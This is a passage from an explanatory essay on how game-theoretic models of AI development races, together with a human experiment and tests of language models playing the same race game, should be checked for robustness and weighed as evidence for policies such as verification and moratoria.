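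The last column compares only pacing and racing, for firms whose choices depend on their current positions and not on how they got there. If firms can also respond to the past, permanent pacing from the threshold is still impossible at a low hazard. But Fudenberg and Koh's proof that the firms must then race forever requires r + λ to be greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in this example. In the first row r + λ is only 3.3, so the proof does not rule out other patterns there.

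### What kind of possibility this is

Fudenberg and Koh's game is a counterexample to the belief that a self-interested firm always does best by racing because its rivals will race anyway. When the hazard is high enough, racing isn't even an equilibrium in the game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar belief, that racing is the dominant strategy for both sides, as a central tenet of "AGI Racing", the position it criticizes.

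Aschenbrenner is harder to refute. In the passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he calls a treaty between the American and Chinese governments "fanciful". The players in the model are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner could also accept the proof and reply that the real hazard is too low for pacing, or that governments can hide too much from each other.

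The model gives some support to the second reply. In one version, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it releases its new system, so a firm that breaks away can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazard, pacing may survive only if this delay is short enough. If the danger above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of the model's time, which don't correspond to any particular number of months. Racing is an equilibrium however short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators.

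The result also depends on where the firms start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and in the meantime they face the danger without any growth in profits. With the same constant hazard of 0.9, two equal firms would rather keep racing if safety needed more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. This matters for Amodei's proposal, which is meant to let safety catch up. A result about firms that start exactly on the threshold doesn't show that companies already well above it would pause.

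The model gives good grounds for accepting an objective possibility. Self-interest can keep rivals at a safe pace if they can see each other's progress and a disaster would end the profits of both. This doesn't require firms to care about the rest of humanity, though Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms did.

It is also epistemically possible that today's AI companies could do this, but mainly because we know so little. Nobody has measured the effective hazard or found the safety threshold. There are more than two companies, and the proof doesn't cover larger groups. If researchers found that the hazard was below the lower cutoff, or that the companies were already too far above the threshold, we would have to rule out voluntary pacing for this industry, at least in the form Fudenberg and Koh describe. Pacing would still be possible for other rivals in safer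 positions.

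## Checking whether a result depends on the model's assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh proved that two firms can hold each other to a safe pace, but only if they start close enough to the safety threshold. They found this limit by changing the starting point and solving the game again. Philosophers call this method derivational robustness analysis. A modeller replaces one assumption, keeps the others, and checks whether the result still follows.

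### Swapping one false assumption for another

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that economic theorists spend much of their time checking whether results depend on a model's assumptions. They sort these assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeller thinks are really at work. Galilean assumptions exclude other influences, much as Mäki's isolations do. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, and the modeller hopes they make no difference to the result.

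One substantial assumption of the 2013 race model is that precautions slow a team down. The absence of regulators is a Galilean assumption. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely, which mainly makes the algebra easier.

That last assumption is easy to replace. Suppose the probability rises in a straight line to a peak at µ/2 and then falls again, so that capabilities bunch in the middle. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risks of disaster are:

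| Capabilities | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Bunched in the middle | 44% | 65% | 65% |

Bunched teams are more often nearly level, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race. The risk rises in all three cases, but the teams are still safest when they know nothing. In this example, replacing a convenient assumption changes the percentages a lot but not the main ranking.

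Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate their view with Krugman's core-periphery model, in which industry can gather in one of two identical regions. Krugman represented transport costs by assuming that a fraction of the manufactured goods shipped between the regions melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting with ordinary transport costs and used a different equation for consumers' tastes. Industry could still gather in one region when transport was cheap, so the result seems to depend on how much transport costs rather than on the assumption that goods melt.

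Sugden doubted that comparing models could support any conclusion about the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that the comparison is no substitute for data. But economists usually trust some parts of a model more than others. If they find the substantial assumptions fairly believable and the iceberg assumption about transport costs absurd, they can reasonably trust the result more once they know it doesn't depend on that assumption.

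### The part that never changes

*Buyer beware* (2011), by the philosophers Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, argues that robustness analysis can help people discover hypotheses but can't confirm them. Some false assumptions remain in every version of a model, no matter how many others modellers replace. Modellers also tend to build the versions with the same techniques, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

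Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, put part of this as a dilemma. If the new assumption is true, the modeller can use it and doesn't need robustness. If it is another idealization, the original worry remains.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) pointed out in their reply, *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, that every model has false assumptions. If a single false assumption were enough to ruin a model, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant wouldn't be describing gravity at all. They conceded that nobody should believe a result just because several sets of false assumptions imply it. Robustness helps only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

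They also defended a limited kind of independence, which only requires the alternative assumptions to be false in different ways. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the independence their original argument needs is unfeasible. The versions of the model share a core, so a modeller who derives the result from one version has more reason to expect it from the next.

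Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, accepts this point and uses it in his defence. He argues that when a result still holds without an assumption, modellers should become less confident that they needed that assumption and more confident that they need the remaining ones. Three critics had objected in 2025 that a proof only shows what was already logically true, so it can't add support. Lehtinen answers that real modellers don't know every logical consequence of their assumptions in advance, so they can learn from a proof. But he calls this gain "non-empirical", because evidence about the world still has to come from elsewhere. Modellers also learn almost nothing by dropping an assumption that everyone already expected to be irrelevant.

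Odenbaugh's dilemma also leaves out the useful case in which the new assumption is false but closer to the truth. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend this sort of partial repair with examples from physics. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, recovered Bohr's results for slow electrons, and correctly predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum, though he still treated the proton as if it had no internal structure. Luo and Chua conclude that scientists can learn where a model is reliable by comparing it with a less idealized one, without ever having a complete description of the world.

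This is harder in economics, where, as Kuorikoski and colleagues note, modellers have no fundamental theory they can use to identify harmful idealizations. Even so, it is sometimes obvious which of two assumptions is more realistic. For example, a race in which luck plays some part is more realistic than one in which it plays none.

### Does information increase danger?

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, and at high enmity public information is never safer than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but add luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

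1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6, and almost always at m = 30. As m grows without limit, the game turns into the two-team version of the 2013 model, just as Sommerfeld's model of the atom turns into Bohr's when the electron is slow.

When the states in this game reveal their capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less and can take more precautions. They may instead discover that they are nearly level, and then each cuts its precautions to get ahead.

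The second effect is weaker when luck matters more. Take two states that know they are exactly level and have both chosen safety s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the gain is es × mε/4. The loss is ε/2, because the state already had an even chance of winning with an AI that is now more dangerous. Gain and loss balance at

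s = 2/(em),

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, the two states choose a safety level of 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.37 when m is 6. Once m is below about 2.2, they choose total safety. In the 2013 model, teams that know they are level take no precautions at all.

With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that know they are weak, and these states restore their precautions more slowly as luck becomes more important. Public information therefore becomes safer than private information when decisiveness is low enough. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at m = 6.

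The general claim that information increases danger is therefore not robust, but part of it holds. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states with private information are never safer than states with no information, however much luck is involved. When states also learn about their rivals, the effect on safety depends on decisiveness, which is a feature of the technology rather than a mathematical convenience.

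Decisiveness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness and connect it with greater secrecy and less attention to safety. They offer the case as an illustration, and other explanations are possible, such as the war itself. But if AI development followed the same pattern, openness between rivals could help early on and do harm later.

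Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. With no information, e = 1, µ = 1.5 and no luck, the risk is 25 percent in the original game. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the risk rises to 62.5 percent. Each state still loses speed by taking precautions, but those precautions now do only half as much to make its own victory safe.

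### Do more competitors mean more danger?

Several models support the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, an extra team never lowers the risk when the teams have public information or no information. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that danger rises with the number of firms when total resources are fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that safety falls as the number of states rises, although they analyse only the case of two states.

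However, extra teams sometimes make the race in the 2013 model safer when information is private. In Polborn's 2025 model, competitors beyond the second also make the players less reckless.

Even if the exceptions turned out to be unimportant, the agreement would support only the claim that more competitors mean more danger if developers gain speed by giving up safety. It would be very weak evidence that developers do gain speed this way, because nearly all the modellers assume it from the start and would have done so whether or not it was true of AI.

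The models also have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalize the 2013 game, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues build on its central idea. If Brundage is right that safety and capability may support each other, all these results could be wrong for the same reason. A better test of the shared assumption that safety work slows development would be to check how long safety tests delay real releases and whether companies that test less get ahead.

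### People in an artificial race

Theorists also usually assume that players work out an equilibrium and follow it. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying people to play. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They told each participant to act for a company in a technological race against one other company.

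In each round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward one and a half. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit for the round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further when it ends wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

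The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. When the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 percent chance of a setback. Tied players face the same risk, but losers do not.

These rules make a little risk very attractive. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, and has an expected payoff of about 99 units even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

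Fernández Domingos and Han compared three maximum risks. They also modelled a population in which players copy successful strategies. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others start with Safe or Unsafe and then repeat their rival's last move. The table compares people's choices from the second round onwards with the model's predictions at its main reference setting, where players strongly favour the strategy with the highest payoff.

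| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

People responded far less to the risk than the model's players did. Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model closer to the data by making its players copy success only weakly and experiment more, but they chose those settings to fit the results.

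Before collecting data, the experimenters had registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that their taste for risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. The results supported neither. The 90 and 60 percent groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10 percent group, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the experimenters added this group later. South Africans also made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group at 60 percent risk, so the lower risk may not be the whole explanation, although nationality didn't significantly predict people's choices.

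The clearest pattern came from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. In their simpler statistical models, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

They also report that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often than those ahead. This finding is less secure than the title of their paper suggests. In their fullest model, after both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When they left out the player's first choice of the race, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler models, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, though not significantly. The result therefore depends on how they set up the statistics.

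Even if the effect is real, fear of falling behind may not be the cause. Losers never suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra money without risk.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers could run such experiments much more cheaply if language models played as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

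GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54 percent, but it played differently. People's choices depended mostly on what their rival had just done, while GPT-5.4-nano's barely did. Each model's play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues identified eleven typical patterns of play, which covered 87 percent of the human and AI players. Humans showed all eleven patterns, but Claude Opus 5 followed only two.

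In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so an experimenter could get almost any result by choosing the description.

A language model may also play the game without keeping track of it correctly. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which might do much better on it.

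In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. But adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races provide little evidence about the effect of competition itself.

### Inside and outside the game

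A laboratory game tests how people act inside the model world. In this game, players often took risks even when the possible penalty was severe, and they tended to take risks when a rival did. A modeller who expects real players to follow an equilibrium closely should take seriously the gap between predicted and actual choices.

The experiment can't show whether AI companies or governments face that game. Unsafe development is faster because the experimenters made it faster, so the results are no evidence that real precautions slow development. Also, only the winner loses money in a setback, whereas the disaster in most race models harms everyone. Participants who would risk their own £2 might behave differently if they could also ruin their rival, or thousands of strangers. And a company's decision to shorten its tests may involve engineers, lawyers and a board, who can argue for weeks and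 sometimes talk to their rivals.

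## Deciding whether an existence result supports a policy

Many findings in race models are existence results, proofs that some outcome occurs in at least one model world. For example, under certain payoffs, two rivals can hold back from racing without anyone forcing them to. A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know much more than whether such restraint is possible in a model.

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) describes a similar problem with policies that have already succeeded in the real world. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided food and health care and taught pregnant mothers how to nourish their children, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh copied the project. Carers there learned at least some of the lessons, but six years later malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere. Cartwright distinguishes "it works somewhere"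 from "it will work for us", and argues that people need a lot of local knowledge to infer the second from the first.

Someone who starts from a race model has even further to go, because the policy has worked only in an imaginary place. Before acting on the result, a policymaker would want answers to four questions:

- Are the real parameters in the range where the result holds?
- How large is the effect?
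- What else would the policy change?
- What happens if the model is wrong?

### Models on and off the bookshelf

People sometimes skip these questions by changing what they claim for a model. Pfleiderer's *Chameleons* (2020) uses that name for models whose conclusions people apply to the economy even though the assumptions have only dubious connections to it. He doesn't object to a "bookshelf model", which only works out what follows from its assumptions, but he thinks anyone who uses one to give advice should first check it against what we already know about the world. His example is a model in which banks do best by borrowing heavily, but which omits almost everything known to be important about banks.

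*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how a chameleon model develops. An economist, Q, proves that X follows from some assumptions. Other people write "Q shows that X", and readers begin to take X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that every model has unrealistic ones, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. They may also call it a bookshelf model, then resume giving advice once the sceptic has left. Rubinstein avoided this by declining to give advice.

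Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, argue that economists should rigorously test doubtful models instead of filtering them out in advance. That is reasonable for a model of inflation, which economists can compare with decades of data. There are no such data on AI catastrophes, so policymakers have to rely more on checking a model's assumptions.

A model can support a policy without every assumption being true. In a comment reproduced in the Japanese blog post *カメレオン* (himaginary, 2014), Paul Krugman suggested asking of an assumption, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" A model of an AI race might be realistic enough to suggest a research project but not to justify a treaty.

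### The RAND game

Abraham and colleagues wrote their RAND paper for policymakers, so they were applying their model to policy from the start. In the basic version, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means giving less priority to reducing risk.

One country develops AGI first and gets a benefit A. The other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or making it easier to build new weapons.

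Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c, or 7.6 − c, and its careful rival expects 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − c. These are one country's payoffs for two values of c:

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
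| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 4 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 2, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back, so the game is one of coordination, like the stag hunt. The line between the two games is at

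c = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is 1.6 here. The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating, before subtracting any cost.

If its rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, and accelerating improves its chance of being first. Accelerating is therefore better by 1.6 however large c is, so both countries racing is an equilibrium at any level of danger.

To choose between the two columns for a real policy, we would need to know c. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for each country on this scale. Then c is 1 if acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and 2 if it adds two. Nobody can estimate that risk to within a percentage point, and the two countries' leaders may estimate it quite differently. Abraham and colleagues say the outcome depends on how the two countries perceive the risks and rewards, and they assume that both perceive them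 the same way.

### What verification would achieve

Abraham and colleagues recommend developing ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments. In all their games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so they suggest that a credible signal of restraint can help.

Verification alone doesn't work in the one-shot dilemma. Suppose inspectors prove to a country that its rival is keeping to the baseline. With c at 1, the country gets 6 by doing the same and 6.6 by accelerating, so it accelerates. Verification would help only if combined with something else, such as a penalty of more than 0.6 for breaking the agreement. The countries could also agree to share more of the benefits. If the second country to get AGI received more than 5 instead of 2, the dilemma would become a coordination game even without a penalty.

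In the coordination game, verification might be enough to get both countries to hold back. When c is 2, holding back gains a country 0.4 if its rival also holds back, but loses it 1.6 if the rival accelerates. It should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too, so an inspection system that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 percent would not change its decision. The confidence it needs is 1.6/c, which falls to 40 percent when c is 4. Verification is therefore most useful when c is high, meaning that both countries already agree that racing is very dangerous.

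The case for verification is different again when the countries choose repeatedly. AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries can earn returns from lesser AI systems. Suppose these returns don't depend on what they choose, and c is 1, as in the dilemma. The countries agree to hold back, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if it catches the other cheating, a strategy known as a grim trigger.

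A country that keeps the agreement expects 6. A country that cheats gets 6.6 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but only 5 if it arrives afterwards. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and the rival responds after one round, cheating is worth 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.16, which is less than 6. Cheating would still be worth less than 6 if the rival took nine rounds to respond, but with ten rounds it would be worth about 6.04. If the chance of AGI were 50 percent per round, the rival would have to respond after a single round to deter cheating. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as AGI gets closer.

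They may have to be even faster in reality. In the repeated game, accelerating affects which country gets AGI first but not how soon AGI arrives. If cheating also made AGI arrive sooner, the cheating country would be more likely to reach it before anyone noticed.

The model gives some support to the advice to invest in verification, but for different reasons in different games. A government that set up inspections without penalties would be relying on the danger being high enough to make the race a coordination game, or on having time to retaliate.

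### A neutral model?

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and hope it will give policymakers a common basis for discussion. It is neutral in one useful sense, because people who disagree about the danger can each put in their own value of c and see what follows without disputing the algebra.

However, the choice of what to put in the model isn't neutral. In the model, one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, so neither can choose to stop, and they can't agree to build nothing. These assumptions exclude a ban from the start, even though a politician might favour one.

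The advice also depends on the assumptions about cost. The countries bear the full cost c as soon as one of them accelerates, and nothing extra if the other joins in. The paper includes this in a long list of assumptions that future work could change. Suppose instead that each country bears a cost of 2 if one accelerates but 4 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 2.4 by holding back and 2 by accelerating. It does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so neither country needs to verify anything.

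With costs of 1 and 3 instead, the game becomes chicken, in which each country wants to do the opposite of the other. A country gets 6.6 by accelerating while its rival holds back. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 3.4 by holding back and 3 by accelerating too. Proof that its rival is holding back would then encourage a country to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, but their analysis assumes that the cost stays the same when a second country accelerates.

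*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds two games but names only one in its title. Citing the paper as showing that the AGI race *is* a prisoner's dilemma would turn it into one of Pfleiderer's chameleons. The paper doesn't go that far, because it states the condition for each game. But its summary suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate. This needs some evidence about c, because when c is above the threshold, two countries that already trust each other can hold back without any new arrangement.

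### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* has the opposite title, but it also contains both games. Which game applies depends on whether the risk of losing control is above a threshold, so its author can deny that the real race is a dilemma only by arguing that the real risk is above that threshold.

One of the targets of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. In a passage the post quotes, he argues that nuclear deterrence is a bad analogy for AGI because a country can keep nuclear weapons unused and retaliate if attacked, but it is too late to respond once a rival has a working superintelligence. He concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

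In the post's game, the threshold is

W/(W + D),

where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is. This is 50 percent only if the two are equal, and it falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. Ash is right that a side whose rival is building does better to build too, unless disaster is certain. His mistake is to conclude that an agreement between the two sides must therefore be unstable.

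The post's author adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that by the standards of the laboratories' leaders, cooperation with China should be possible. But this also depends on how bad they think doom would be compared with winning, which we can't infer from their probabilities. A reader commented that winning might be as good as doom is bad if the winner could use the resources of the entire reachable universe as it wished. That would raise the threshold back to 50 percent. The laboratories' leaders also can't sign a treaty with China, so their governments' beliefs may matter more.

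In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace objects to inferring that racing benefits countries and companies from the fact that they are doing it. She argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish. The RAND payoffs support her objection. Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium whether c is 1 or 2, so an observer who sees them racing can't tell whether they are in a dilemma or have just failed to coordinate.

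The economist Dani Rodrik has warned against confusing a model with *the* model, as an interviewer puts it in Prospect's *Dani Rodrik when economics works and when it doesn’t*. Asking whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma invites that confusion, because the answer may differ between companies and governments and may change as the danger becomes clearer.

### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

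In their moratorium model, Roussel and colleagues give a safe win a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C. When the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win.

The model has four kinds of "world". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

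For two states with equal capabilities and the lower of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty, the model's formulas give Preemption when C is less than about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. So if a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 10), each state should pause even if its rival doesn't. With twice as much uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then does less to secure a win.

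The pause in this model could describe a temporary halt that works perfectly and lasts until the technology is safe, but not an agreement never to build superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win with a perfectly safe superintelligence, and equally capable states each have an expected payoff of 0.5. This limits the model's support for a moratorium, even though its argument seems much stronger than RAND's because pausing no longer has to depend on trust.

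The model is easy to adapt to a ban by assuming that if nobody builds, each state keeps the present situation, which it values at 0.5. A state that breaks the ban alone is certain to win and expects a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, so it does better to keep the ban if C is more than about 2.3. A ban can therefore also be in each state's interest, though the catastrophe has to be somewhat worse than before.

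But Safe Harmony disappears. If the rival is already breaking the ban, somebody will win with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe whether or not this state joins the race. Joining gives it an even chance of winning, worth 0.425, however large C is. A ban therefore always depends on trust, and its supporters need verification just as much as RAND's two countries do.

The three models now look quite similar:

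| Model | What both sides do when they hold back | When this is an equilibrium | When racing stops being one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop AGI at the baseline pace | c is more than 1.6, with the numbers above | Never |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Pause until one can win safely | C is more than about 1.6 | C is more than about 8.9 |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Build nothing | Risk is above 10 percent, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good | Never, unless disaster is certain |

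(The two figures of 1.6 are a coincidence, since c already allows for how likely a catastrophe is and C doesn't.)

None of these papers contains a measurement showing which side of its threshold the United States and China are on. Roussel and colleagues do offer evidence that people are taking the cost of losing control more seriously. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic AI risks), and the safety institutes that several governments have since founded.

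This is good evidence that concern grew between 2023 and 2025. It is weaker evidence for a moratorium, because the decision also depends on the size of the prize, which governments may have come to value more highly too. Most of the evidence is Western, and the polls are of Americans, so we can infer little from it about how Chinese leaders weigh that concern against the prize. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there currently appears to be only limited room for a moratorium.

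### What an existence result can do for policy

An existence result can still refute a bad argument. The moratorium model refutes the claim that a self-interested state should race no matter how dangerous racing is, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result refutes the corresponding claim about firms. Both refutations hold whatever the real parameter values are. But neither counts against the view that a treaty could work but probably won't.

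Researchers can also use a model to decide what to measure. In the RAND game, much depends on x, the chance that a careful country still comes first. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.45 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.4 and turns the dilemma at c = 1 into a coordination game. Measuring how much speed developers gain by cutting safety work may be easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Finding that they gain little would make cooperation more plausible, even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

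A policymaker who has such measurements still has to work out how the policy would operate in practice. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, recommend writing down each step between a policy and its intended result. For each step, they look for the support factors it needs, "derailers" that could stop it, and safeguards against those derailers. In one of their examples, a tax on sugary drinks, raising prices reduces sales only if shoppers notice the increase and mind it. Manufacturers in that example also found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they didn't have to raise prices as much.

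The same method works for an agreement to hold back on AGI. Inspectors report that the rival is keeping to the baseline, and leaders believe the report and order their own companies to do the same. The support factors include leaders' ability to control the companies and their trust in the inspectors. A secret project could derail the first step, as could a new training method that used too little computing power for inspectors to notice. Protection for whistleblowers might be a safeguard. The repeated game also requires the whole sequence from cheating to response to be quick compared with the time left before AGI.

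Other models can help show what else the policy would change. Inspectors who report on a rival's progress also reveal how close the race is, and in the 2013 game that knowledge can make disaster much more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a newer RAND paper, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If sabotage is a realistic option, a map of the rival's data centres would help saboteurs as well as inspectors.

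This suggests a way to design verification, though it doesn't show that verification would backfire. A neutral body could report only whether each country had kept to the agreed limit, and keep the details of the countries' capabilities and facilities secret. This would preserve what verification contributes in the RAND games while revealing less of the information that does harm in the other games.

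### When the stakes are extreme

Some people may object that this asks for too much evidence, because the mere possibility that racing could end in human extinction is reason enough to stop. The RAND game gives this precautionary argument some force. Suppose c is 100 and the other numbers stay the same. Holding back then leaves a country 1.6 worse off than accelerating if its rival accelerates, but 98.4 better off if its rival holds back too. It should therefore hold back even if it thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that its rival will.

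But c is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the probability that acceleration causes one, and an existence result doesn't establish that probability. If the harm is 10,000, c is 1,000 when acceleration adds a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and one millionth when it adds a one in ten billion chance. A proof that disaster can happen in a model world is compatible with either value. Applying the forum post's lowest threshold, 1 percent, also requires showing that the real risk is that high.

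Even if extinction is infinitely bad, the mere possibility that racing causes it isn't enough to justify restraint, because restraint might cause extinction too. Suppose racing creates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if the leading developer wins and a 30 percent risk if its more reckless rival wins. If both race, the leader wins 80 percent of the time, and the overall risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent. If the leader pauses to make its own system perfectly safe, its chance of winning falls to 50 percent, and the overall risk rises to 15 percent. If the rival's risk were also 5 percent, the same pause would cut the overall risk from 5 to 2.5 percent.

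This comparison depends on how reckless the rival is and how much ground the leader loses by pausing. How bad extinction would be doesn't affect it, because that is the same on both sides. Roussel and colleagues assume that any state that races runs the same risk, so in their model a pause by one state can't increase the danger. A reader who relied on the model for advice about whether one state should pause alone would miss the possibility that pausing increases the danger. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014) makes the general point that a model's assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger.

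Pointing to a possibility on the other side doesn't settle the matter, though. Pfleiderer notes that nobody gives equal weight to the theory that central banks determine inflation and the theory that the height of male actors does. Someone who opposes a pause because a reckless rival might win should likewise have some reason to think that such a rival exists and is close enough to take the lead.

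The precautionary argument works best for measures that would do little harm if the model behind them were wrong. If governments fund the development of inspection methods and the race turns out to be a one-shot dilemma, they have wasted some money. An extra month of testing also does little harm when no rival is within a month of the leader. A plausible mechanism and a modest probability are enough to justify measures like these.

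Pausing alone is different, because a mistake could cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. A joint moratorium with good verification falls between the two. It gives a reckless rival less opportunity, but it could fail if someone builds in secret, and it would delay any medical advances that superintelligence might bring. To recommend one, a government would need at least rough estimates of how dangerous racing is and how quickly inspectors could discover a secret project.

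## Separating inputs from results when a model has numbers
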